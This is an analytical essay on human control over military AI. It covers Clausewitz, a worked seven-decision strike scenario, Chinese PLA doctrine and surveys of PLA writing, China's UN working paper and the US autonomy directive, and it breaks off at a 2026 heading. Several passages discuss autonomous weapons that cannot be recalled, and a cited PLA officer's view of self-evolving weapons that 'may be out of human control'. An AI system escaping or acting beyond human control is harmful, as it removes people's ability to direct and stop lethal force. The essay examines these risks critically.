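# Human control in military AI: the doctrine that war remains a political act led by people

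## War as politics, and where people decide in a modern strike

Human control in military AI is the question of which decisions in war people must make themselves and which they may hand to software or machines. Armed forces now use AI to sort intelligence, propose targets, compare plans and guide weapons. Chinese military writers, Western strategists and many governments hold much the same doctrine, that AI changes how armies fight but war remains a political act, so people must be the ones who start it, direct it and answer for it. Opponents of this doctrine expect an armed force that waits for human decisions to lose to one that does not. Diplomats have argued over autonomous weapons for more than a decade. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the members of a United Nations convention on conventional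 weapons gave themselves two more years to work out an instrument on autonomous weapons, with no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

The doctrine takes its first premise from a book of the 1830s.

### Clausewitz on war

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought against Napoleon, died in 1831 before finishing his main work, *On War*, which his widow published. It starts from the picture of a duel and defines war as force that one side uses to compel the other to do its will. By that definition alone, war tends towards extremes, since each side has reason to outdo the other's effort until one of them can no longer resist. Real wars seldom go that far; they pause, stay small or end in bargains. Clausewitz explained the difference by the political aims of the fighting. A government that wants a border province will accept fewer losses than one that fears for its survival, and it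 will stop when the losses and effort outweigh the value of the province. This reasoning led to his best-known claim, that war continues policy by other means. He wrote that war has its own grammar but not its own logic, meaning that the techniques of fighting are peculiar to war while the reasons for it come from politics.

Clausewitz also described war as a "wondrous trinity" of passion, chance and reason. Passion means hatred and enmity. Chance leaves room for a commander's courage and skill, and reason is part of war because policy uses war as its instrument. He tied passion more to the people, chance more to the army and reason more to the government. Echevarria (2017) argues in *War's Changing Character and Varying Nature* that modern readers lose much of the theory when they drop the people, army and government and keep only the abstractions.

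Readers of Clausewitz disagree about how fundamental politics is to war. The American Interest's *A Clausewitz for Every Season* (2007) argues that war's inner nature is violence, and that war is not inherently a political instrument. This reading weakens the slogan that war is political by nature. It may still help the case for human control, because people can lose hold of a purpose that they bring to the violence from outside.

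The last idea the doctrine depends on is friction. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," Clausewitz wrote. He compared the commander to a traveller who expects an easy last stage and finds no horses, bad roads and a dark night. Fog can keep a battery from firing at the right moment, and rain can make a three-hour march take eight. An army looks like a machine, but it is made up of individuals, and even the least important of them can cause delay. In *Concluding Remarks, Book 1*, Clausewitz grouped danger, bodily exertion, information and friction together as general friction. As War on the Rocks puts it, this is a condition in which every action takes place, not an object a commander could find and remove.

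### Nature and character

Military writers today usually summarise this by distinguishing the nature of war from its character. The nature of war is what they hold to be true of every war, namely that it is organised violence between opposed wills, for a political purpose, under uncertainty. Its character is how people fight in a given age, which changes with technology and society. An essay on AI from the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, uses these terms and credits Clausewitz with the distinction. Mewett (2014) does the same in *Understanding War’s Enduring Nature Alongside its Changing Character*, responding to claims that technology is changing the nature of warfare.

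The attribution is shaky, because Clausewitz did not hold the nature of war fixed. He did use both words in *On War*, calling his first book "On the Nature of War" and a later chapter "On the Character of Modern War". But Echevarria, a historian who has worked at the US Army War College, points to papers from 1812 and 1813 in which Clausewitz wrote, on behalf of a circle of Prussian officers, that the nature of war had changed because the French Revolution had brought a whole people and its hatreds into the fighting. In a chapter revised near the end of his life, Clausewitz still called war's nature composite and variable. On Echevarria's reading, usually only the character of war changes, but occasionally its entire nature changes too.

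The distinction between war's fixed nature and its changing character dates from the 1990s. American military authors used the two words interchangeably until early in that decade, according to Echevarria's *War's Logic*. *Dueling Natures* (Echevarria, 2008) recounts that soldiers had long believed war's nature was unchanging, but airpower enthusiasts now claimed that information technology would lift the "fog of war" and so change that nature. Advocates of land and sea power, who wanted large reserves as a hedge against surprise, disagreed. The two camps compromised by agreeing that technology could change war's character but not its nature. Echevarria finds this compromise awkward, because if war's nature were strictly unchanging, every war would follow the same pattern, and if one escalated, all would. Its defenders can reasonably mean that hostility, chance and purpose are present in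 every war, in proportions that vary greatly.

That weaker claim is enough for the doctrine's first premise, but it implies less than the slogan suggests. When someone claims that AI will change the nature of war itself, a defender can always reply that a conflict without those elements would no longer count as war. Because this reply is a matter of definition, it is safe from refutation but cannot help a general decide whether to let a machine fire.

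### Weapons, software and loops

The Pentagon calls a weapon system autonomous if, once someone has activated it, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). This includes weapons that an operator can override but that need no further input to attack. An earlier version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the deletion, but it changes little because the Pentagon defines an operator as a person. Whoever launches such a weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The weapon need not contain AI. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous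 Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

A decision-support system is software that sorts data and proposes targets or plans but formally leaves the decision to a person. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir developed for the US military. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that 20 people in an American army corps used Maven to do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

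The "loop" in this literature is the cycle from finding a target to attacking it. With a person in the loop, someone must approve each action. With a person on the loop, someone watches and can stop it. With people out of the loop, no one can step in. A person's place in the loop depends as much on orders as on engineering. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone, which can run a whole mission while an operator only supervises, though its maker's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack.

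Commander's intent is a statement of an operation's purpose and limits, within which subordinates use their own judgement when the plan fails or they lose radio contact. In the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, or OODA loop, devised by the American air force officer John Boyd, the side that completes the cycle faster leaves the other reacting to a situation that has already passed. Writing in The Forge, an Australian defence website, Shaheer Ahmad reports that AI optimists hope machines will complete the cycle faster than people can. Much of the debate over military AI concerns whether a machine can act that fast and still stay within a commander's intent.

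### One strike, seven decisions

Suppose a large state closes a strait to the ships of a small republic and sends truck-mounted missiles to a coastal fishing town. Weeks later, the republic attacks one of the launchers. Seven decisions come between the closure and the explosion: (1) going to war, (2) setting the aims of the campaign, (3) writing the rules of engagement, (4) proposing a target, (5) approving it, (6) releasing the weapon and (7) calling off the attack.

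The republic's cabinet decides whether to go to war. Software can already sort satellite images and intercepted messages for the cabinet and estimate what the neighbour will do next. It can also mislead the cabinet. The Hoover Institution essay warns of fabricated videos of public figures, and of pressure to act at once when a machine indicates an imminent attack. The cabinet still has to decide how many lives an open strait is worth, which depends on what the republic's people and rulers value.

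The cabinet and its senior commanders then choose the aims (decision 2). They want the strait open and do not want the neighbour's government to fall. AI can draft and compare plans for either aim. Just Security describes "agentic warfare", Scale AI's term for software agents that plan, test and carry out multi-step actions and offer commanders courses of action. This is a vendor's account of where its products are going, so it is weak evidence of how well they perform. People decide what result would be enough, and the commander turns that decision into intent, which here is to stop the missiles from reaching ships and leave the town standing.

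Rules of engagement (decision 3) are orders on when, against whom and with what means a force may attack. Defense One's (2026) outline of how an American command prepares strikes includes "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools, and a lawyer who tells the commander what various strikes would entail. Software can instantly check a proposed strike against such a list, but officers, lawyers and ministers must decide what goes on it and how much danger to the townspeople they will accept. This decision matters more if the republic means to use an autonomous weapon, because the target description, area and hours that officers set in advance will determine what the weapon hits.

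AI already does most at decision 4, proposing a target. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports, citing senior officials, that commanders in the American air campaign that began in February 2026 relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons. Tech Brew cites a former Israeli chief of staff as saying that one system could generate about 100 targets a day, whereas the army had previously found about 50 a year. But Tech Brew also reports that in American military tests as of 2024, two years before the Iran campaign, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time. In the republic's case, the software flags a truck under netting behind the fish market. An analyst can ask whether it is a launcher or a refrigerated lorry, and can look for targets that the software missed.

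Someone must then approve the target (decision 5). Software can estimate the blast and the number of people nearby. The law of war also requires a judgement that the harm to civilians would not be disproportionate to the military gain, and the value of that gain depends on the aims of decision 2. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a video reported by DefenseScoop. The next month he told reporters that "humans are always in the loop in this process", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026). Both statements are a commander's account of his own command. His forces struck 1,000 targets on the opening day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to official figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*.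 These totals show the pace of the campaign but not how long anyone spent on a given target.

Releasing the weapon (decision 6) need not follow immediately, and the scene may change in the meantime. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a tank formation scatters before a drone swarm reaches it, and it is unclear whether the original approval would cover hunting each tank. The republic's officers would face the same doubt if the launcher drove off among other trucks. Ukrainian intelligence reports that the V2U, a Russian drone, selects and attacks targets without an operator. If that is right, machines can already make this decision. A person may keep the final release, or may release the weapon into an area and let it choose the truck.

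Calling the strike off (decision 7) requires a working radio link, enough time, and a reason. Software can abort when the picture no longer matches the target description, but it can also continue without an operator. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing the data link, when the operator could no longer stop the attack. The Hoover Institution essay adds that a human override slows the response and may leave a period of vulnerability. If the neighbour offers to reopen the strait while the missile is in the air, a person who knows what the war is for would turn the missile away, but even a perfect target-recognition system would continue because nothing about the truck has changed.

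"In the loop" is therefore a vague description unless it is tied to a specific decision. An officer may approve every release without having helped choose the targets, and a minister may set the aims without ever learning what the software proposed. Distinguishing these decisions also matters after a disaster. On 28 February 2026 bombs hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. Klare cites press reports that an investigation held the United States responsible. That finding alone does not establish at which of the seven points the mistake arose, or whether software contributed to it.

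### The doctrine as an argument

National versions of the doctrine differ in ancestry; the Chinese one also draws on Mao's teaching that people, not weapons, decide wars. Their common core is short:

1. War is political: people use force in it for a political purpose.
2. Only people have political purposes.
3. Therefore people must lead in war.

The first premise holds in the modest form that Echevarria allows, in which purpose is present in every war to some degree. The second is hard to deny of present-day systems, which pursue objectives that someone has set for them. Together, the premises imply that every war has the purposes of some group of people behind it. That is a statement of fact, and neither premise says what people must do. The republic's cabinet could take decisions 1 and 2, hand the other five to machines, and still fight a war as political as any that Clausewitz saw.

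The argument for keeping a person at decision 5 or 6 needs a further premise. One possible premise is that fighting may drift from its purpose when nobody who holds that purpose is watching, which can be tested against evidence. Another is the moral claim that only a person can answer for a killing. Ahmad, in The Forge, argues that a commander's judgement remains central because AI learns patterns from existing data, while war is shaped by the unforeseen. That claim is about what machines can do, and would no longer hold if they improved enough. The step from "war is political" to "a person must decide" needs testing, and the answer may differ across the seven decisions.

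## The Chinese doctrine that people lead and machines assist

Chinese military writers make a longer argument than that three-step one for why people must lead. They draw on Lenin's view of whose purposes a war serves and Mao's theory of who wins it. Today's writers have added an argument about responsibility, which owes little to either man and is now their main reason for the conclusion.

### Lenin and Mao on war

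Vladimir Lenin studied *On War* in Switzerland in 1915, copying passages into a notebook and commenting on them. He agreed with Clausewitz that war continues politics by violent means, and he used the idea to argue against socialists who backed their own governments in the First World War. Clausewitz had assumed that a government's policy represents the interests of the whole community, but Lenin thought it represented those of the ruling class. He therefore believed that to understand a war, one had to ask which class was waging it and what that class had been pursuing before it began.

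Mao Zedong adopted this view and added a claim about weapons. Japan had invaded China in 1937 with a much better equipped army, and some Chinese thought defeat was certain. In the lectures published as *On Protracted War* (1938), Mao replied that weapons matter, but "it is people, not things, that are decisive". He argued that a large country whose population understood and supported the war could wear out a stronger invader.

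This is a theory of how wars are won, and it doesn't cover which decisions a commander must make in person. By "people" Mao meant the soldiers and peasants whose numbers and morale would settle the outcome. An army might win through the endurance of millions while letting software release its missiles, or lose because the population had stopped supporting the war even though an officer approved every shot. Determining the outcome of a war is easily confused with making the decisions in it, and Mao's phrase is still in use. Writers in the Chinese military press of 2023 held that humans will always be the decisive factor in winning and losing wars, according to Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* That claim can be true whether people or machines pick the targets.

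Mao also wrote in 1938 that the Communist Party commands the gun and must never allow the gun to command the Party. The Party would not command a weapon that nobody directs, so it has its own reason to keep people in charge. Yet Chinese officers seldom make this argument in print. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched the military's main newspaper and found that operational arguments about command outnumbered arguments about party control by well over 20 to one. Lim warns against reading too much into the ratio, because professional responsibility and party control are not separate in the Chinese military. A writer who defends the commander's authority may also be defending the Party's.

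The Marxist tradition also contains an argument that gives machines more weight. Liu (2023), a Chinese army colonel, starts *The New Evolution of Warfare* from Friedrich Engels's view that people fight with the same kinds of tools they use to produce things. Engels added that once armies can use a new technology, it changes how they fight almost by necessity, and often against the commander's will. An officer can hold both views by applying Engels to how armies fight and Mao to who wins. But if technology changes fighting whether commanders like it or not, it could also change how much is left for them to do.

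### Intelligentized warfare

Intelligentized warfare is the Chinese military's term for war in which AI is the main source of advantage. Xi Jinping, who heads both the Party and its military commission, wants the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to be a world-class military by the middle of the century. In 2020 he summed up its modernization as mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, explains how these build on one another. Mechanization gives the PLA modern weapons in quantity. Informatization connects the weapons and turns what they detect into data. This produces more data than people can handle, and the PLA needs AI to manage it, to automate weapon systems and to speed up decisions.

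Much of the Chinese writing on the subject concerns the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it. Major General Zeng Haiqing, of a provincial military district, has described systems that can see, understand, learn and think, and that make "instant kills" possible. Chinese writers want both this speed and human decisions, but the two are in tension because an officer needs time to check, for example, whether a truck is a launcher.

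Chinese writers usually describe AI as producing a new *form* of war, much as Americans speak of its character. Liu treats mechanized, information and intelligentized war as successive forms, each with its own weapons and methods. The political nature of war stays the same from one form to the next. These writers can therefore predict a complete upheaval in fighting without giving up anything they have learned from Lenin or Mao.

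### Who stands behind the texts

The texts differ in authority, but readers abroad often quote them as if they were equally authoritative. The *Science of Military Strategy* is a textbook that China's National Defense University revised in August 2020. China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook* describes it as a core text for senior officers on planning and conducting wars, with new material on intelligentization since the 2017 edition. *In Their Own Words*, from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, ranks it higher, presenting it as a "capstone document" on China's current military strategy. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) interprets the 2020 edition as making intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict.

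A book of this rank is good evidence of what the PLA teaches the officers who will hold senior commands, but it is not an order that commanders must follow. The institute produced its English version with an automated translation engine, so the choice of "lead", "dominate" or "control" in a particular English sentence about people and machines is not a reliable basis for an argument.

PLA Daily is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Party commands the armed forces. Lim points out that nothing appears in it without institutional authorization. Its contributors include officers and researchers of many ranks and posts, and Wang and colleagues list authors from an air defence brigade, a provincial military district, the Academy of Military Sciences and several military universities. The commission is willing to see their arguments in print, but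 it cannot adopt all of them, because contributors contradict one another on what AI may take over.

The newspapers of the individual services rank below PLA Daily. *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) is a signed article in one of them, People's Navy. It belongs to a series meant to help naval personnel understand intelligentized warfare and Xi's call for unmanned combat forces. Liu's article, a signed English-language essay in a Hungarian military journal, has even less standing. Official statements to foreign governments are a separate category. They commit the state in public, but diplomats write them for other diplomats.

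### The case in its holders' terms

The most common argument concerns responsibility. According to a 2025 PLA Daily article cited by Lim, AI cannot determine who should command and who should take the blame, because only a human commander can carry war's risks and answer for them. A commander who orders a strike on a town can lose his post, stand trial or carry the memory for the rest of his life. Nothing comparable can happen to a program. If he just forwards what the program proposes, his superiors will punish someone who did not really choose the strike. The person who will answer for the strike must therefore have the authority to refuse it.

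This argument would hold even for a system that never mistook a lorry for a launcher, because the system still could not be held responsible for killing the launcher's crew. That makes it the most durable part of the Chinese case, but it does not settle how directly the responsible person must be involved in each strike. Commanders already take responsibility for standing orders that others carry out hours later.

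The best-known statement of the doctrine appeared in PLA Daily on New Year's Eve 2024. The article favoured a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", according to *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, a South China Morning Post report published in The Star. Under this model, machines analyse data and suggest actions, and commanders make the final decisions. The article argued that AI lacks self-awareness and cannot reflect on its actions. Its algorithms set its limits in advance, so its answers often lack originality, while a human commander can adapt and exploit an enemy's weakness. Its reasoning is also a "black box", and a person who makes the final decision can guard against errors that nobody can trace. The article added that even autonomous missile defences typically leave the final decision to an operator.

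The slogan summarizes the model poorly. Taken literally, it would have people set the aims and the rules of engagement and leave machines to release weapons and call off strikes. But the author wants people to make the final decisions, which must at least include approving targets. Machines also help with the planning by running simulations and proposing courses of action. In the republic's campaign, software would help draft the plan, officers would choose among the drafts, and an officer would still have to approve the missile launch. "People decide and AI assists at every step" would be closer to the argument.

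Takagi summarises further reasons that PLA Daily contributors gave in 2023. The legal and moral argument is that AI does not understand the laws of war and has no ethics or empathy, so a system that escaped control might kill civilians indiscriminately, and a person in the loop should regulate what it does. Another argument concerns data. Machine learning works well in civilian life because companies have vast numbers of labelled examples, whereas intercepted signals and reconnaissance pictures arrive without labels. The enemy also adds to what Clausewitz called friction by camouflaging forces and planting false information, so a system that looks for correlations in this material will learn some that are not there.

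Some of these writers also warned that military operations could move faster than political leaders can decide, so that a crisis escalates without anyone intending it. This argument does more than the other Chinese arguments to supply the premise that the bare doctrine lacks, because leaders cannot steer fighting that is over before they hear of it. It applies most strongly to going to war, setting its aims and calling off attacks, and less to whether an officer must look at each target.

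In the articles examined in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a study by CNA, an American research organisation that works for the US Navy, human dominance also includes the decision to start fighting. This requirement of human initiation is easier to satisfy than human dominance. A minister can initiate an operation just by ordering it, but dominance requires him or his officers to keep leading the machines throughout.

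Several of these reasons would weaken if the machines improved. Better data would answer part of the complaint about training, and a system whose reasoning engineers could inspect would no longer be a black box. PLA Daily contributors already dispute the claim about originality. In 2023, contributors expected AI to find weaknesses that people had not noticed and to use tactics that defy human common sense. They pointed to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself and beat an earlier program that had learned from human games. Unlike war, board games have fixed rules and no hidden information. Still, the argument that people should command because they are more creative depends on an advantage that other writers in the same newspaper expect to disappear.

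One of the 2023 arguments holds only until the technological singularity, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence. In Takagi's summary, AI can approach human intelligence but not surpass it before then, so humans will rule the battlefield for the foreseeable future. Yet according to the same passage, humans will *always* be the decisive factor. Only Mao's thesis could justify the "always", and that thesis was not about who approves targets. Three weeks after the New Year's Eve article, the newspaper also printed Rong and Hu (2025), *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, on artificial general intelligence.

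### What the surveys counted

Quotations can make the Chinese military sound unanimous or divided, depending on who selects them, so several researchers have examined larger bodies of text.

CNA surveyed 52 articles published between October 2017 and December 2020 by media outlets tied to the Party, the government and the PLA. The prevailing view was that humans should remain dominant, though a minority of writers favoured full autonomy. The sample is too small to measure how many officers held either view, and it predates the large language models that changed the later discussion.

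Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, studied a narrower and more complete set, all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. Of these, 132 dealt with intelligentization or military AI. Forty discussed military decision-making, compared with 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on influencing what people think and 10 on battlefield awareness. The application discussed most often was decision-making, which the doctrine reserves for people.

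Some of these articles describe how AI might take over planning and decisions in phases. First, commanders consult a language model trained on past wars. In the next phase, a commander states what he wants and the model writes the reconnaissance plan, the firing plan and eventually the whole operational plan. This reverses the formula "humans plan and AI executes". Finally, AI runs the entire process from planning to combat and dominates decisions on the battlefield. One argument for expecting this last phase is that AI had outscored more than 90 per cent of candidates in the American bar exam, so it might well surpass most commanders too. That is weak evidence, because a bar exam has known answers and no one is trying to deceive the candidate. Still, an authorized article in the military's own newspaper anticipated AI dominating battlefield decisions in the same year that other articles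 insisted people would rule the battlefield.

Lim's survey covers the longest period. Lim selected about 57,000 articles dealing with AI, command or party control from more than 145,000 published in PLA Daily between January 2018 and June 2026. The number that explicitly gave the human commander final authority over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the number mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513. Lim concludes that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the insistence on human command.

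The figures support that conclusion, though the rise is smaller than it looks. About one AI article in 21 asserted the commander's authority in 2018, and about one in 16 did so in 2025. The fairer comparison is with articles linking AI specifically to command, which roughly tripled while the assertions multiplied by 3.4. So most of the increase came from the newspaper publishing more about AI and command, and the share of writers who reassured readers about the commander grew only a little.

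Lim acknowledges the method's limits. Computer searches found combinations of words such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop", and neither a person nor a trained classifier sorted the articles. Such a search records how often a framing appears. It may count an article that mentions a human in the loop only to describe American practice, and it may miss one that expresses the framing in unusual words. It gives a passing phrase the same weight as a sustained argument. It also doesn't show which decisions the commander is to keep, since "the commander decides" could refer to the plan of campaign or to a single missile.

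A count also cannot show what officers believe. Lim treats the articles as evidence of "institutional commitment", meaning a position that the military has authorized for years and declined to revise, and makes no claim about sincerity. This is a sensible reading, since an organisation may repeat a principle because everyone accepts it or because its leaders fear that some do not. Lim's wider argument, about Xi's purge of senior commanders, starts from the suspicion that Xi may hope machines can make up for officers he distrusts.

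Surveys of more technical writing show a different emphasis. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-linked journals and newspapers, published between January 2024 and July 2025, along with statements by senior officers. They found extensive discussion of faster kill chains and of practical problems such as scarce data and commanders who know little about AI, but little about AI acting beyond human control or the risk of escalation. An earlier CSET study of 58 journal articles, published from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics, also found that the writers were optimistic about using AI to detect, track and strike targets.

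This seems to contradict Takagi, who reports that PLA Daily discussed loss of control and accidental escalation at length in 2023. Much of the difference probably comes from the type of publication. Contributors to a newspaper's theory page write about what war is and who should command it, while engineers in a technical journal write about getting data from a drone to a battery. If so, the people who build the systems may encounter the doctrine of human dominance mainly as a principle that others are responsible for upholding. Wang and colleagues caution that journal articles may not reflect how the PLA operates, and the same is true of newspaper articles.

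### Liu's three stages

Among these writers Liu is unusually explicit about where the development leads, and the article is valuable because it follows the logic of unmanned warfare further than the reassuring slogans do. Liu, a colonel, served at the PLA's Army Training Centre and attended a Hungarian general staff course in 2020–21. The article's references have access dates of December 2020, so Liu probably wrote it during the course, well before it appeared in 2023. By then the journal's editors had lost contact with Liu, and they printed the text unabridged for its insight into Chinese thinking. The article is one officer's opinion and has no institutional backing.

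Liu expects unmanned operations to pass through three stages:

1. People lead. They control the operation completely, and unmanned systems assist them.
2. Unmanned systems lead and people assist. Human control is limited, though still critical, and most of the operation depends on what the platforms can do alone.
3. People write the rules and machines act. Designers lay down in advance how the machines should behave in various conditions, and the machines then carry out the operation by themselves.

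Human dominance, meaning that the person leads and the machine assists, is already gone at stage 2, where Liu explicitly reverses the roles. Stage 3 is harder to judge because people finish their part before the operation begins and no longer work alongside the machines.

Suppose the republic's navy reached that stage. Its officers might instruct a group of drones to search a strip of coast between midnight and dawn, attack missile launchers, and hold fire whenever more than a few people are nearby. The cabinet has decided to go to war and chosen its aims, and the officers have written the rules. The drones make every later decision, from proposing a target to calling off the attack.

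A defender of stage 3 could say that people still dominate, but exercise their control earlier. An admiral who sends a submarine out of radio contact still commands it, and its captain has not taken control of the war. Liu gives this view some support by describing how people and weapons grow apart physically but closer "cognitively". Human thought enters the weapon when engineers design it, when soldiers train with it, and when people improve it after each battle. Those who wrote the rules and those who launched the drones can also be held responsible for the result.

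The comparison with the submarine fails because its captain understands what the war is for and can recognise when an order no longer serves it. The drones can only apply the conditions that somebody wrote down. Like the missile already in flight, they would carry on after an offer to reopen the strait unless a rule covered it. Good rules could cover this case, but not every case, and the enemy will look for the ones they miss. Liu is more hopeful and expects the side with better algorithms to dispel the fog of war, but the PLA Daily writers' concerns about camouflage and false data give a stronger reason to doubt it.

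In the third stage, people still initiate the war and the operation, but not each attack. They remain dominant only in the reduced sense that they write the rules, and only if they can still change those rules or stop the machines once they have started. Liu's description doesn't include that power. It is also the most literal version of "humans plan and AI executes" in any of these texts, which suggests that the slogan guarantees little unless a commander also makes the final decision.

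Liu separately divides intelligentized warfare into automatic, autonomous and self-evolving forms. In the automatic form, weapons run fixed procedures after receiving an order. Liu says the major powers have mature technology for this form and are investing heavily in the autonomous one. Self-evolving weapons would learn from experience, improve themselves and acquire abilities that nobody expected. They "may be out of human control", Liu writes, and how to limit them will become a new topic for research. People would then lose even the reduced form of dominance, since a weapon that rewrites its own behaviour may not follow rules written for an earlier version. Liu treats this as a problem to solve once such weapons exist and does not propose forgoing them.

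### What China tells other governments

China's most specific promise concerns nuclear weapons. When Xi met President Joe Biden in Peru in November 2024, the two agreed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The pledge specifies both the decision and who must make it, which few statements about conventional weapons do. Both leaders gave up little by agreeing, since neither had an obvious interest in handing that decision to a machine.

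The official language on other weapons is broader. Beijing has stressed the need for "human control over the technology" in papers submitted to the United Nations, as The Star notes, and its 2025 submission on military AI calls for an approach centred on people. The call for a people-centred approach is weaker, because it could mean that a person must approve each attack or merely that the technology should serve human welfare. The defence ministry also issued a statement on 11 March 2026, in the second week of the American air campaign against Iran. Such a statement publicly commits the government, unlike a signed newspaper article, but it is not an order to the troops.

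In the UN talks on conventional weapons, where the wording could one day become law, China has been more exact and has asked for less. A working paper that it submitted in 2022 separates unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. It gives the unacceptable kind five features:

- the weapon is lethal;
- no person intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task;
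- nobody can terminate it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, as long as they remain under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with the law of war.

If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, the definition covers almost nothing that an armed force would want to buy. A weapon that attacks regardless of its target would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy, and using it would already be illegal. The republic's drones are lethal, act alone all night and, if they carry no radio, cannot be recalled. But they attack only launchers and do not learn on their own, so they lack two of the five features. They would not qualify as acceptable either, because nobody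 could suspend them. They fall between the two categories, so a treaty that prohibited only unacceptable weapons would leave them lawful.

The requirement that people can suspend a weapon at any time is the more demanding half of the Chinese position and the half relevant to Liu's third stage. A force of machines acting on rules written in advance could meet this requirement if it had a working recall signal and someone was available to send it and knew when to do so.

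## Human judgement or human control: American, allied and humanitarian positions

American policy puts less weight than the Chinese working paper on recalling a weapon, and more on how people design, test and approve it beforehand. It rests on command judgement, the idea that commanders must be able to apply their own judgement to the use of force, though not necessarily to each target. The Red Cross, the campaign for a treaty and many governments ask instead for meaningful human control, under which a person must understand, direct and be able to stop a use of force. Both camps accept that people must lead in war and answer for it, but they disagree about what a person must know and do when a weapon strikes.

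### What the American directive requires

The main American text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It binds the whole department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

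The directive's glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "target selection", but not "appropriate". At the UN talks in 2018, American diplomats argued that no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon, and that the appropriate level can differ between kinds of warfare and even between the functions of one weapon. On this view, a ship's captain who switches on a defensive gun as missiles approach has exercised judgement, even though the gun then selects its targets faster than the crew could.

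Several design requirements make the phrase more specific. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what state the system is in, and switch its functions on and off. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The department aims to reduce the risk of hitting the wrong target to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to the lowest possible level, which would require never firing.

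How much scrutiny a weapon gets depends on who selects its targets. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is designed to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. If an officer picks out a particular truck-mounted launcher and fires a homing missile at it, the missile is semi-autonomous. If she sends a drone to attack any launcher of that type, the drone is autonomous. The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still find, identify and rank targets and time the shot, provided that the operator decides which targets to engage.

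Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second. Among other things, they check that the design leaves room for human judgement and accounts for the risk to anyone who is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. For the second approval, tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change so much that the old approval no longer covers them.

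Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles, as long as they fire only at objects, not people, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets would have to go through the review, but the directive does not prohibit it.

### What the directive leaves open

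The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, pointed out that the 2023 revision again did not explain "appropriate levels". The think tank CNAS (2023) observed that the phrase has been central to the American position at the UN, so changing it would have been very significant. The phrase's flexibility is useful to the Pentagon because one rule can cover both a ship's gun and a drone that hunts for targets. But it also leaves outsiders with almost no way to show that a particular weapon breaks the rule.

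Outsiders also lack the facts to judge whether the review restrains anyone. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review or would do so. Without a public list of approvals and refusals, the procedure is evidence of little more than what the department intends.

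The directive has other gaps. It does not cover cyber operations, mines or systems that are not weapons. Targeting software such as Maven therefore probably falls outside it unless the software forms part of a weapon, even though such software already proposes many targets. The directive also binds only the Pentagon. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that it does not apply to the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones abroad. Human Rights Watch adds that the directive allows sales to other countries, which end exclusive US control over the weapons.

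The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The rule on human judgement still applies, but senior officials lose their main opportunity to check whether a weapon complies with it.

### The American changes of 2026

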